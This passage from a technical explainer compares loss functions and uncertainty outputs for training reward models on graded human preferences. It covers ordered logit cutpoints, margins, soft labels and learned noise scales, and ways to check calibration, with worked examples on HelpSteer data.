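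Wang and colleagues interpret the grade in two different ways when they argue for the weighted loss. They want the model to learn more from answers that differ greatly, which treats the grade as intensity. They also expect the loss to be more robust to errors because raters make more mistakes on slight preferences, which treats the grade as reliability. Both effects may be real, and a developer who doesn't know what the grades measure might reasonably like a loss with some justification either way. But the weighting can still be harmful for a pair like Q, where a rater who grades only the size of the difference would lead the loss to give a guess the highest weight.

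### A grade as an interval

Afsharrad and colleagues use the ordered logit model, a standard statistical method for ranked categories. It formalises the cutpoints from earlier sections. With cutpoints of 0.3, 1.2 and 2.5, a rater says "slightly better" when the impression falls between 0.3 and 1.2, "better" between 1.2 and 2.5, and "much better" above 2.5. Impressions between −0.3 and 0.3 are ties, and the negative cutpoints mark preferences for B. The loss for a "better" label is

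$$L=-\log\big[\sigma(2.5-g)-\sigma(1.2-g)\big].$$

The expression in brackets is the probability that the impression falls in the right interval. It is highest when the gap is at the interval's midpoint, so the best gap is 1.85. For "slightly better", the best gap is 0.75. "Much better" has no upper cutpoint, so the probability keeps rising as the gap grows.

| Loss | What "better" means | Best gap for one label | Push at a gap of 2 |
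|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A win | No limit | Widen, 0.12 |
| Margin of 2 | At least 2 units better | No limit | Widen, 0.50 |
| Soft label of 0.85 | An 85% chance of winning | 1.73 | Narrow, 0.03 |
| Weight of 2 | Two wins | No limit | Widen, 0.24 |
| Ordered logit | Between 1.2 and 2.5 units better | 1.85 | Narrow, 0.07 |

The upper cutpoint makes this loss the most natural of the four for grades of intensity. If every rater calls the clean answer in P "slightly better", the model learns a gap of 0.75, however many raters there are. A soft label can also limit the gap, but the developer has to choose the limit, whereas the ordered logit learns its cutpoints from the data along with the rewards. To keep the cutpoints in order during training, Afsharrad and colleagues have the model learn the distances between them and force these to be positive.

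One version of the loss makes the cutpoints for A and B mirror each other, and another doesn't. The version without mirroring could fit a rater habit such as favouring whichever answer comes last. HelpSteer2's raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, though this may be because stronger models wrote the second response more often. The mirrored version usually did better on benchmarks.

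Another of their losses, the all-threshold loss, adds up a penalty for every cutpoint. Each penalty is a margin loss that pushes the gap up if the cutpoint is below the grade and down if it is above. With the same cutpoints as before, a "better" label has five cutpoints below it and one above, so the upward pushes are stronger and the best gap is 2.34. Because this loss doesn't come from a probability model, its best gap has no simple interpretation.

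**The cutpoints need a penalty.** At a gap of 1.85, the ordered logit gives "better" a probability of only 31%, because the noise is wide compared with the interval. Doubling the gap and all the cutpoints raises this to 57%, and multiplying the original values by ten raises it to over 99%. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every reward gap in the training data is already in the right interval for its label, scaling up in this way always lowers the loss, so the rewards and cutpoints can grow without limit.

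The model fixes the width of the noise at 1, so multiplying the rewards and cutpoints by ten means assuming that raters are ten times as precise. Disagreement between raters normally limits the scale, because the loss for labels in the wrong interval grows with it. But a large network trained repeatedly on one label per pair can memorise even contradictory labels, so the scale can still grow. Afsharrad and colleagues therefore add a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared cutpoints. The strength of this penalty partly determines the units of reward, so reward gaps aren't comparable between models trained with different penalties.

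The paper's claim that the penalty ensures a finite solution seems too strong. "Much better" has no upper cutpoint, so a flexible enough model can keep lowering the loss on pairs with that label by widening their reward gaps indefinitely, even if the cutpoints stay fixed. Developers still need to stop training early or limit the rewards in some other way.

**What the model assumes about noise.** Every pair has the same noise, and every rater has the same cutpoints. Both P and Q violate the first assumption. At P's gap of 0.75, the model predicts that 26% of raters will prefer the answer with the spelling mistake, when almost nobody would. On Q, suppose half of the raters call A "much better" and half call B "much better". The best gap is 0, but at that gap the model predicts such strong grades only 15% of the time. The grades contain clear evidence of unusual noise, and the model has no way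 to represent it. (Khorasani and colleagues deal with this by letting the noise vary by prompt.)

If raters grade confidence, the ordered logit will wrongly treat their grades as preference intensity, just as a margin would. A rater who is certain about P chooses "much better", and the model learns a gap above 2.5 for a typo. Learning the cutpoints does not help, because their positions don't change what raters meant.

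The learned cutpoints captured some information about HelpSteer2's grades. On 448 held-out pairs, the model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and was within one grade 72.5% of the time. Always predicting no preference would have scored roughly 22% and 55%, judging by how common each grade is in the dataset. The model's accuracy on validation data was higher, at about 55% and 85%.

Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted cutpoints to reward models that had finished training with other losses. The best of these predicted 16.1% of grades exactly and 48.7% within one grade. They conclude that cutpoints and rewards must be learned together, but always predicting no preference would have done better, so the cutpoints may just have been a poor fit.

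In another test, shifting the training labels by one grade hardly changed the model's benchmark scores, even when every label was shifted. Cutpoints can adapt to such shifts, for example if all raters become more lenient. But the benchmark only measures which answer gets the higher reward, so the test doesn't show whether the gaps between rewards stayed the same size.

### Letting one preference set the margin for another

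Adding up the sizes of grades, or even ordering them, requires raters to use the words consistently. Chittepu and colleagues avoid this by asking which of two preferences is stronger. The reward gap of the weaker preference then becomes the margin for the stronger one:

$$L=-\log\sigma(g_{\text{strong}}-g_{\text{weak}}).$$

This loss doesn't require choosing how many units "much better" is worth. If the stronger preference has a gap of 1 and the weaker one a gap of 1.5, the push to widen the stronger gap is 0.62, compared with 0.27 for the ordinary loss. The push falls to 0.12 once the stronger gap is 2 units larger than the weaker one.

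Without a fix, training could also lower the loss by shrinking the weaker gap, even to the point where the model preferred the rejected answer. Chittepu and colleagues therefore treat the weaker gap as a constant when they compute the update. They also keep the margin between 0 and 10, so a weaker pair that the model ranks in the wrong order contributes no margin.

Only the stronger preference in each comparison gets an update, so the choice of comparisons affects how often each preference is updated. When comparisons are chosen at random, a preference stronger than 90% of the others gets roughly nine times as many updates as one stronger than only 10%. Chittepu and colleagues point out that random comparisons therefore weight preferences by strength as well as setting margins.

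They also tried giving every preference the same number of updates. This improved accuracy on held-out pairs but led to worse answers from the trained language model, perhaps because it learned too much from weak, noisy preferences. (They used direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.)

No people compared preferences in these experiments. Some labels came from differences between AI ratings, and others from GPT-4.1-mini, which judged pairs drawn from 5,000 preferences. Some people might misunderstand the question of whether their preference is stronger on P or Q, and pick P because they are sure of it. The loss would then make the typo's gap larger than the dose's. It might be better to ask which wrong choice would be worse for the user. Reading two prompts and four answers also takes time, although a rater who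 has just judged both pairs could answer in a few seconds.

### Using a model's certainty as strength

Developers without grades have tried to infer preference strength from reward models. In an early example, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same choices in different orders. They defined preference strength as the reward for the answer the rater chose minus the reward for the other answer, averaged over the ten models.

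For about 25% of the training pairs in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, the average was negative, meaning that the models together scored the answer the rater had rejected higher. The researchers had GPT-4 label a validation set, and its labels matched the originals for 95.6% of the 500 strongest preferences, 54.4% of those near zero and 16.4% of the 500 weakest. They concluded that preference strength can help identify wrong labels. Reversing the labels on the weakest fifth of the training data improved the reward model.

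They also used the average gap as a margin, so that stronger preferences would get larger gaps. It therefore served as a measure of both how likely a label was to be correct and how much better the chosen answer was. Their examples don't reveal the conflict between these uses. The strong preference was for refusing to give out a singer's home address over supplying it, a difference that is both important and obvious. The ambiguous pair consisted of two nearly identical questions about running.

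The method would set the wrong margin for both P and Q. It would find a large gap for P, so it would correctly treat the label as reliable but give it too large a margin. For Q, it would find a gap near zero, which rightly suggests that the label might be wrong, but the resulting small margin would train the new model to score the two doses as about equally good.

Taking margins from the model's own gaps also makes those gaps grow each time the process is repeated. If 73% of choices favour A, the ordinary gap is 1. Using that gap as the margin on the same choices raises it to 1.65, and using 1.65 as the next margin raises it to about 2.2, so the gap more than doubles without any new information about the answers.

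For the strongest tenth of the data, the researchers found that soft labels improved training much more than margins did. With ordinary labels, the loss on these pairs quickly fell to zero and the model learned superficial patterns. Soft labels prevented this by limiting the gap between the two responses' scores. They helped here by controlling overfitting, so their benefit is not evidence that raters doubted those choices.

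More recent work on AI raters is clearer about using certainty to measure reliability. The 2026 study *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence* also proposes keeping all the labels and weighting them by confidence, instead of discarding the less confident ones. This doesn't fully separate preference intensity from rater confidence, because an AI rater's probability often comes from its own reward gap. A confident label may mean a large difference, an easy decision or a bias the model learned from its training data.

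Weighting handles doubt differently from a soft label. If a label that is right with probability $p$ gets a weight of $2p-1$, then a label with 70% confidence gets a weight of 0.4. When the reward gap between the two answers is 0, this weight and a soft label of 0.7 both give a gradient of 0.20 towards widening it. The soft label stops widening the gap at 0.85, while the weighted label continues to widen it slowly. The soft label teaches the model that the answers are close, whereas the weight only makes the model learn less from that label, which suits Q better.

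### Matching the loss to the labels

If raters answer separate questions about size and confidence, the loss can use the size to set the target for the gap, for example through the ordered logit, and the confidence to set the weight. The label for P then has a small target gap and counts almost fully, with a weight of 0.98. The label for Q has a large target gap and a weight of 0.4. Even at that weight, a mistake about the size or direction of a large difference can do a lot of harm, so it makes sense to have a pharmacist check Q before anyone trains on it.

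When the meaning of the grades is unknown, the ordinary loss is the safest starting point. It still treats small, obvious differences like large ones, but it does not add a second assumption. Developers can then try the weighted loss and keep it if it helps on pairs where they know both the right answer and how serious a mistake would be.

| What the labels measure | Loss that fits | What has to be true |
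|---|---|---|
| Size of the preference, in words | Ordered logit | Raters share cutpoints, and noise is similar across pairs |
| Size of the preference, in numbers | Squared error on the gap, or a soft label of $\sigma(\gamma d)$ | A number means the same thing on every prompt |
| Whether the difference passes a set size | Margin | Raters agree on that size, and very large gaps do no harm |
| Which of two preferences is stronger | Margin taken from the weaker preference | Raters compare sizes and ignore how obvious each choice is |
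| Confidence in the choice | Ordinary loss with a weight of $2p-1$ | Stated confidence matches how often raters are right |
| Expected agreement | Soft label | Forecasts are right on average |
| Choices by several raters | Ordinary loss on each vote | Developers treat the gap as the odds of a choice, not as value |
| Size and confidence, asked separately | A loss for size, weighted by confidence | Raters keep the two answers apart |
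| An unknown mixture | Ordinary loss without the grade | There are enough choices to learn from |

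## Giving the reward model separate outputs for size and uncertainty

Giving doubtful labels less weight limits how much guesses affect a reward model, but the model still outputs only one number per answer. A developer who sees a gap of 1.5 between two answers can't tell whether the raters were sure or close to guessing. A second output for the spread around the gap would keep that information.

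### A model of both answers

The two-question form collects each rater's choice, confidence and preference size. The model below uses all three. It combines standard parts, mainly Thurstone's noise scale and ordered cutpoints, but does not come from a published paper.

For each pair, the reward model outputs an expected gap $g$ and a spread $s$. The spread describes how far the true difference could plausibly be from $g$. The three labels then depend on the outputs in different ways:

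- The probability of choosing A is $\Phi(g/s)$.
- The size grade depends on $|g|$, with cutpoints in units of reward.
- The confidence grade depends on $|g|/s$, with cutpoints in units of the spread.

The loss adds up how improbable each label is under the model. All three labels come from one impression, so a developer should count them as less than three independent pieces of evidence.

If raters gave exact numbers, one division would recover the spread. With $d$ for the stated difference and $p$ for the stated confidence,

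$$s=\frac{d}{\Phi^{-1}(p)},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into standard deviations. For pair P (the spelling mistake), a difference of 0.5 with 99% confidence gives $0.5/2.33$, or about 0.2. For pair Q (the drug doses), 1.5 with 69% gives $1.5/0.50$, or about 3. These are the spreads from the earlier example, and choices alone could not have supplied them.

The division breaks down near a gap of zero. A rater with no leaning either way expects a difference of 0 and is 50% confident, whatever the spread, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Just above zero it is unstable. If the rater on Q said 60% instead of 69%, the estimated spread would double to about 6. (The payment for switching that Chambers and colleagues propose has the same problem, because someone with no leaning would switch for nothing however large the possible difference.)

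The word "suppose" on the form largely fixes this, because the stated difference is then positive even when raters have no leaning. Writing $z$ for $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ and $\phi$ for the height of the normal curve, the spread is

$$s=\frac{d}{z+\phi(z)/p},$$

and the expected gap is $zs$. The table compares the two wordings for a plain difference of 1.5 and a difference of 3.0 under the supposition, which describe roughly the same belief at 69% confidence.

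| Stated confidence | Spread from the plain question | Spread from the "suppose" question |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Cannot be calculated | 3.8 |
| 60% | 5.9 | 3.3 |
| 70% | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 80% | 1.8 | 2.5 |

At 50% confidence, "trivially" now implies a small spread and "critically" a large one. The form therefore distinguishes between two answers that are nearly equal and two that the rater can't judge.

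Separate confidence cutpoints for each rater can correct for raters who misjudge their own accuracy, which better wording can't do. Suppose a rater marks 90% confidence on pairs like Q but is right on only 69% of them. With a stated difference of 3.0, the formula gives a spread of 2.0 instead of 3.0 and an expected gap of 2.6 instead of 1.5. If test pairs reveal the 69% accuracy, the model can treat "90%" from this rater as half a standard deviation. Estimating that 69% with a standard error of 5 points takes about 86 test labels at that grade, so the model would have to use the average rater's cutpoints for raters with few labels.

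The correction also assumes that a rater is miscalibrated by the same amount on every subject. Someone may be well calibrated on essays but far too confident about medicine. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the same limitation in models that give each rater one reliability, $\beta$, which multiplies the reward gap. On a gap of 1, a rater with $\beta=2$ picks the better answer 88% of the time, and one with $\beta=0.5$ picks it 62% of the time. Some newer models let reliability vary with the type of prompt.

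Without ground-truth labels for preference size, the model can learn that one rater says "greatly" where others say "somewhat" on the same pairs, but not who is right.

### The closest published models

*Mixed Likelihood Variational Gaussian Processes* (2025) combines choices with confidence ratings and learns the cutpoints. In one experiment, five people touched 50 pairs of 3D-printed surfaces, said which felt rougher and rated their confidence from 1 to 9. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person, using 100 random splits of the pairs into 20 for training and 30 for testing. Adding the confidence ratings improved predictions of the choices for four of the five people.

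The fifth person gave the top rating 48% of the time and never gave a rating below 3, so their ratings provided little information for estimating the cutpoints. The researchers suggest a calibration stage before data collection. Raters who mark 99% whenever they have a preference would cause the same problem in a labelling project.

This model has one hidden gap per pair and no separate spread, so it uses confidence as a measure of preference strength. That may do little harm when every pair is a comparison of two textures by the same hand. For AI answers, the model would give pair P a large gap because raters are sure about the typo.

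Economists have built the uncertainty half of such a model. In *Decision uncertainty in multi-attribute stated preference studies* (2016), Dekker, Hess and colleagues asked people in the Netherlands to choose between options for reducing flood risk, and then asked how uncertain they were. Their model gives each respondent a hidden level of uncertainty that affects both the follow-up answers and the choices. Uncertain respondents chose more randomly and opted out more often, and accounting for this raised the estimated amount people would pay. Stated doubt can therefore inform a noise scale, and the noise scale can change the estimated values. However, respondents did not grade the size of their preferences.

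*Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), a study of personalised vibration feedback, similarly uses reported confidence to set how much weight its model gives each comparison. Combining these methods for language models would mainly require new data, with the same raters reporting both preference strength and confidence on the same pairs.

### Margins with a learned noise scale

Khorasani and colleagues work with the single grade in existing datasets and try to learn the noise from the prompt. They use DPO, in which the reward of a response is how much likelier the trained model is to write it than the original model was, on a logarithmic scale. With $g$ for the reward gap in favour of the chosen response, $m$ for the margin set by the grade and $q$ for the prompt's noise scale, the two versions of their method compute

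$$\frac{g-m}{q}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{g}{q}-m$$

and put the result into the usual logistic loss. The authors call the left-hand version "whole-residual" and the right-hand one "advantage-only".

Suppose "much better" has a margin of 3. The whole-residual version trains the model toward a gap of at least 3 on every prompt, and a larger $q$ only makes the loss less sensitive to falling short. The advantage-only version trains the model toward a gap of at least $3q$, which is 1.5 when $q$ is 0.5 and 6 when $q$ is 2.

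The whole-residual version measures margins in units of reward, which suits grades of intensity, while the advantage-only version measures them in units of noise, which suits grades of confidence. The advantage-only version could put P and Q in the right order even if the grades expressed only confidence. If P is graded "much better", a margin of 3, with $q=0.5$, and Q is graded "slightly better", a margin of 1, with $q=2$, multiplying each margin by $q$ gives required gaps of 1.5 for P and 2 for Q. All of this depends on having the right value of $q$.

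Choices alone can't provide it, but known margins can if no set of numbers assigned to the responses reproduces them all as differences. In the simplest qualifying case, the same pair appears with two different margins. If the whole-residual score is 1 with a margin of 1 and 0 with a margin of 3, then

$$q=\frac{3-1}{1-0}=2,$$

and the gap is $2\times1+1=3$.

Real data almost never meet the condition. In the HelpSteer3 training data, 22,112 of the 22,756 prompts have only one pair of responses. Excluding comparisons of a response with itself, 12 prompts qualify. In 11 of them, the same pair appears with different grades, and in the other, the comparisons form a closed loop. In HelpSteer2, none of the 6,765 prompts qualify. Even the 12 are of limited use, because the scores remain hidden and two different grades for one pair may just mean that the grades are noisy.

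Khorasani and colleagues therefore estimate the scale indirectly. They divide the prompts into five groups and train five pilot models, each on four of the groups. They use each pilot to compute reward gaps for the group it did not train on, then train a small network to predict a scale from features of the prompt by minimising the whole-residual loss on those gaps. They keep the scale between 0.5 and 2, with a geometric mean of 1 over the training prompts, and freeze it before training the final model.

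The resulting scale measures how the pilots' gaps compare with the margins, which depends on more than noise. If the margin is 3, a pilot's gap of 1 pushes the scale up and a gap of 4 pushes it down. A prompt can therefore get a large scale because raters found it hard or because the pilot was trained on too few prompts like it. In an earlier experiment that trained the scale and the language model together, most gaps were smaller than the margins, and the scale ended up near its maximum of 2 for almost every prompt.

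Response length can also distort the scale. DPO adds up contributions from every token, so gaps vary more on prompts where response lengths vary more. Khorasani and colleagues prove that variation in length alone can give two prompts different scales, even when their margins and gaps per token are identical. The strongest version of their method divides each response's reward by the number of tokens in that response.

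The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter model trained with each method beat the model trained with ordinary DPO, on 800 HelpSteer3 prompts. A tie counts as half a win.

| Method | Wins against DPO | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Margins, constant scale | 54.75% | 51.38–58.19 |
| Margins, learned scale, advantage-only | 53.31% | 49.87–56.69 |
| Margins, learned scale, whole-residual | 55.81% | 52.38–59.19 |
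| SimPO (adjusts for length, ignores grades) | 58.94% | 55.56–62.38 |
| Margins adjusted for length, constant scale | 56.56% | 53.13–60.00 |
| Margins adjusted for length, learned scale | 65.31% | 62.00–68.56 |

The learned scale made a clear difference with the length adjustment but little without it. The length-adjusted model with a learned scale beat its constant-scale counterpart on the same prompts 57.69% of the time (54.31 to 61.00). The table gives no reason to prefer one placement of the margin over the other, and for a smaller model, which placement did better depended on the test set. We therefore can't tell from these results which quantity HelpSteer3's grades measure.

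Skywork, a separate reward model, judged these answers, so the wins show that Skywork scored them higher, not that people preferred them. In a test with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the same model won 21.62% of comparisons with GPT-4-Turbo's answers after an adjustment for length, compared with 17.83% for the constant-scale model and 16.39% for the DPO model. The agreement between the two judges is reassuring, but each method had only one training run, and the intervals account only for the choice of test prompts.

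Another experiment in the paper shows that a scale can help without measuring noise. The researchers trained a network to predict the scatter in raters' grades from the prompt. On new prompts, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.015 with the actual scatter. Yet a 1-billion-parameter model trained with the resulting scale beat DPO 56.0% of the time on 400 prompts and 54.4% on 800, compared with 50.5% and 50.6% for fixed margins. Khorasani and colleagues therefore do not claim that their scales recover the noise in raters' judgements.

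The method also takes a lot of compute. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the five pilots needed 1,133 training updates in total, compared with 150 for the final model, though developers can reuse the pilots for other versions.

### Rewards as distributions

Other reward models output a distribution of possible rewards for each response. The model in *Diverging Preferences* predicts the mean and variance of this distribution. To compare two responses, training uses Thurstone's formula for the noise in the difference between their rewards, which accounts for the correlation between the rewards. Fixed cutpoints turn the difference into labels. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant preference. Training fits the predicted share of each label to the share of raters who chose it.

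A reward model with separate outputs for size and uncertainty can represent a conflict that a model with one fixed noise scale can't. When the mean difference is 0, it predicts a significant preference for one response or the other 62% of the time if the spread is 3, but only 13% of the time if the spread is 1.

The extra output did not reduce accuracy. On MultiPref, the model agreed with 66.4% of raters' preferences, against 66.3% for a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority choices. Its score for telling contested pairs from agreed ones rose from 0.458 to 0.615, where 0.5 is chance. A baseline that also predicted means and variances, but learned only from which response won, reached just 53.3% accuracy and 0.549. One likely reason is that wins alone don't fix the units of the spread, whereas ties and grades do. (The baseline also treated the two rewards as independent, so the comparison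 doesn't isolate the cause.)

A spread attached to a single response works badly for pairs like P. For example, a poem that divides raters and a copy of it with a spelling mistake might each have a spread of 2. If their means differ by 0.5 and their errors are independent, the model predicts that 57% of raters will prefer the correctly spelled version. If the errors had a correlation of 0.995, it would predict 99%. During training, the researchers set the correlation from the share of raters who called the pair a tie, but few would call this pair a tie. They used no correlation in testing.

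*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each response a probability for every score from 1 to 9. The model reads the prompt and the response, and the probabilities it assigns to the digits 1 to 9 as the next token become the distribution. The probability that A beats B is the chance that a score drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's:

$$P(A\succ B)=\sum_{i>j}p_A(i)\,p_B(j).$$

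The reward is the average score. The paper interprets a wide distribution as low model confidence and a distribution with several peaks as disagreement among raters.

The training loss does not guarantee either interpretation. For a pair with one label, the loss is lowest when the chosen response always scores higher than the rejected one, and the paper proves that training pushes the two towards opposite ends of the scale. Training therefore pushes the scores apart in the same way for the typo in P as for a dangerous dose. For an evenly split pair, the loss is lowest when each response wins half the time with no ties. If one response always scores 5, the other can achieve this by scoring 4 or 6 with equal probability, or 1 or 9 with equal probability. Both distributions have two peaks because the loss penalises ties, and the votes don't determine how far apart the peaks are.

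A second version gives the scores a firmer meaning by having annotators label each response bad, normal or good. Training then moves the probability for that response's score towards 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, respectively. Once all the probability lies in the labelled ranges, the scores of the two answers in P can differ by at most 2 if both are good. The scores of the good and bad doses in Q would differ by at least 4.

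On role-playing data, the quality labels raised the overall score more than the distribution did. A Bradley–Terry model with margins scored 64.2, the ordinal model 64.3 and the ordinal model with quality labels 65.4. With general data added, the scores were 67.9, 68.1 and 70.2.

The paper also reports calibration error, the average difference between a model's probabilities and how often it was right. This error fell from 26.7% for the untrained 32-billion-parameter model to 10.6% after ordinal training and 5.2% with quality labels. The test checked the probabilities against bad, normal and good labels that GPT-4o and people had verified, so it supports using them as estimates of quality. It does not test whether a wide distribution corresponds to doubtful or divided raters.

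### Three sources of uncertainty

*Diverging Preferences* interprets the spread as how much a response divides raters, while the ordinal paper interprets it as the model's confidence. *Joint Reward Modeling* (2026), which trains a reward model for edited images, represents each reward as a normal distribution to allow for inconsistent annotation. This kind of output therefore has at least three interpretations that call for different actions.

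| Source | Example | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| A rater's doubt | Lay raters compare two drug doses | A reference sheet or an expert |
| Conflict among raters | Some people want a short answer and others a long one | Knowing which kind of user is asking |
| The model's lack of data | The prompt is about a subject missing from the training data | More labels on similar prompts |

A spread of 3 could come from any of these or a mixture. The joint model at the start of this section is meant to represent doubt, and it fails when raters conflict. If half choose A, half choose B and all are 99% sure, the split requires a gap of 0, but the confidence grades require a gap of 2.3 spreads. No single pair of outputs satisfies both, so the model needs separate gaps for different groups of raters. If everyone is 50% sure instead, a gap of 0 with a large spread fits well.

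*Evaluating Artificial Systems for Pairwise Ranking Tasks Sensitive to Individual Differences* (2019) uses confidence in a similar way to separate subjectivity from uncertainty. It assumes that people with no confidence would repeat their choice 50% of the time, those with intermediate confidence 75% of the time, and those with full confidence every time. For a 2–2 vote, the variance of the choices is 0.25. If all four raters have intermediate confidence, $0.75\times0.25$, or about 0.19, of that comes from uncertainty, and the remaining 0.06 comes from lasting differences between them. The calculation depends on the assumed percentages, which researchers could check by asking raters the same questions again.

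Uncertainty from the model's lack of data needs a different method. A network trained to output a spread learns how widely the labels scatter on familiar prompts, but that training doesn't ensure a large spread on unfamiliar ones. Developers can train several models and measure how much their gaps differ. If five models give gaps of 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5, the mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.8. If each model also outputs a spread of about 3 for the raters' doubt, developers can report that separately from the 0.8 for the lack of data.

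Wang and colleagues measured this second kind of spread by training ten reward models on the same choices in different orders. In one example, the average gap was 9.16, with a standard deviation of 0.99. In another, the average gap was −5.86, meaning that the response the rater rejected scored higher on average, and the standard deviation was only 0.75. The gap varied about as little across models in both cases. Because all ten models were trained on the same data, they could share its errors, so the spread is a minimum estimate of what the model has failed to learn.

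### Using the spread to train a language model

The survey gives the exact solution to the usual training objective, which is reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original language model. Each answer's original probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ is its reward and $\tau$ the strength of the penalty, and the results are rescaled to total 1. A developer with a spread for each answer could replace $r$ with

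$$r-\lambda s,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much uncertainty counts against an answer.

Suppose a language model starts out equally likely to give either of two answers. The first has an expected reward of 2 and a spread of 3, and the second has an expected reward of 1.5 and a spread of 0.2. With $\tau=1$ and no uncertainty penalty, training raises the probability of the first answer to 62%. With $\lambda=0.5$, the adjusted rewards are 0.5 and 1.4, and training lowers it to 29%.

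Penalising uncertainty makes most sense when the spread reflects the reward model's lack of data, because training favours answers with high scores, including scores that are high by mistake. If 100 answers are equally good and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score will be too high by about 2.5 on average. The usual penalty for moving away from the original model limits this problem, but it applies even where the rewards are reliable. An uncertainty penalty can apply mainly where they are unreliable, but it will also make the language model avoid good answers of an unfamiliar kind.

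Penalising raters' doubt can bring back the problem that the second output was meant to solve. The penalty reduces the gaps for P and Q to $0.5-0.2\lambda$ and $1.5-3\lambda$. Once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.36, fixing the typo gets a higher reward than giving the right dose, and at 0.5 the right dose gets no reward. The spread is more useful here for deciding which pairs to send to a pharmacist. The survey describes methods that choose new comparisons by how uncertain the reward model is, and some that also choose the rater. A method that treats raters' doubt as a lack of data could keep collecting lay raters' guesses about Q.

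How to handle conflict among raters is more a policy question than a statistical one. Penalising answers that raters disagree on would favour bland ones, when it may be better to ask the user what they want. *Diverging Preferences* used its ordinal-score classifier to find prompts that need such a decision. Of the 50 prompts the classifier rated most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, 21 involved disagreement over whether to comply or refuse, and 8 were open to several readings. The classifier scored only 0.648 at detecting contested pairs, so people would still have to check what it flags.

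The form of the spread limits how developers can use it. Khorasani and colleagues' scale depends only on the prompt, so subtracting it would lower the reward of every answer to that prompt equally and leave the trained model unchanged. Dividing the reward by it would make the language model learn least on the prompts with the largest scales, which may include medical questions. The joint model computes a spread for a pair of answers, but during training each answer is scored on its own. A developer could instead compare each new answer with a fixed reference answer to the same prompt, but would have to write or generate a reference for every prompt.

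Adding a second output to a reward model takes almost no extra compute to run. Using five separate models to measure uncertainty from lack of data takes five times as much compute as using one, both in training and in scoring, because all five must score every answer the language model tries.

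## Checking what the trained reward model has learned

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the answer raters chose gets the higher reward. Accuracy depends only on which reward is higher. Suppose one model has a reward gap of 0.5 for pair P (the spelling mistake) and 1.5 for pair Q (the drug doses), while another has gaps of 4.60 and 0.85. Both models rank both pairs correctly, so their accuracy on these pairs is the same.

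The two reward models have different effects when used to train a language model. An edit that fixes the typo but replaces the right dose with the wrong one would change the total reward by 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.0 under the first model and by 4.60 − 0.85 = +3.75 under the second, so only training on the second would encourage the edit.

### Accuracy and gaps at each grade

The easiest check is to calculate accuracy separately for each grade, as Meta did for Llama 2. Low accuracy on weak grades doesn't necessarily mean the model is poor, because raters disagree on those pairs too. If two raters choose the same answer in 60% of "slightly better" pairs, no model can predict a single rater's choice in more than about 72% of them.

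It also helps to calculate the average reward gap at each grade. The gap should grow with the grade, but this alone is weak evidence that the model has learned preference intensity. A model trained without grades will often show the same pattern, because strong grades tend to go with lopsided choices.

Pairs with an obvious but trivial difference are a better test. A developer can make hundreds of pairs like P by adding typos to good answers. A model that has learned intensity should rank nearly all of them correctly but with small gaps between the two rewards, whereas a model that has learned the odds of a choice will have large gaps. The size of a gap depends on the model's units, so it makes sense to divide each gap by the model's median gap over a common set of test pairs.

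### Calibration against fresh votes

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two responses' reward scores implies a probability that a rater will prefer the higher-scoring one, and developers can compare that probability with new votes. Such checks go back at least to 2022, when *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues) examined the calibration of Anthropic's reward models and its implications for reinforcement learning.

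Suppose a model gives its favoured answers an average probability of 75% across 200 pairs, but new raters choose those answers 66% of the time. The model is overconfident on these pairs. Dividing the gaps between its reward scores by about 1.66 would correct the average without changing which answers it favours. A developer should then test the correction on other pairs, since the same divisor may not suit every kind of prompt.

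Calibration tests should use the votes of individual raters. If each rater independently has a 75% chance of preferring A, the majority of three raters will prefer A 84% of the time. A model that correctly predicts 75% would therefore look underconfident when tested on majority labels. Removing pairs with high disagreement from the test set causes a similar error.

Good calibration doesn't show that reward gaps measure preference intensity. If nearly all raters slightly prefer the same response, a calibrated Bradley–Terry model must give the pair a large gap, even though the preference is weak. A model whose gap matched the weak preference would fail the calibration test, unless it had a separate output for the spread of raters' judgments. The test therefore suits developers who want to predict choices or whose model has both outputs.

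Calibration can also break down when the language model starts writing new kinds of answers. Bai and colleagues tested for a related problem by splitting their data in half and training a reward model on each half. They then trained language models on rewards from one and scored the answers with the other. The two reward models' scores agreed well up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave higher average scores. This test can reveal errors specific to one half of the data, but it would miss any confusion between intensity and confidence in the labels, because both reward models would learn it.

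### Predicting held-out grades

A model with cutpoints also predicts a grade for each new pair. The ordered logit of Afsharrad and colleagues predicted 60.2% of HelpSteer2's training grades exactly and 95.7% within one step. Those figures fell to 29.7% and 72.5% on held-out pairs, so much of what the model learned did not carry over.

The ordered logit's predictions were wrong by 1.06 steps on average, compared with 1.73 to 2.67 for the reward models whose cutpoints Afsharrad and colleagues fitted after training. The published distribution of HelpSteer2 grades implies that always predicting "no preference" would be wrong by about 1.40 steps, so the ordered logit learned something useful. But the other models are a poor comparison, because the researchers fitted their cutpoints to reward gaps on pairs the models had already trained on, which may differ greatly from gaps on new pairs. Fitting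 the cutpoints on a third set of pairs would be fairer.

These scores also combine the direction of a preference with its size. A model that ranked every pair correctly but graded every difference "better", the middle grade, would get about 28% of grades exactly right and 78% within one step without any information about size. No real model gets every direction right, so the ordered logit probably did learn some size information. A clearer measure would use only the pairs that the model ranks correctly and compare the accuracy of its predicted grades with that of always guessing the most common grade.

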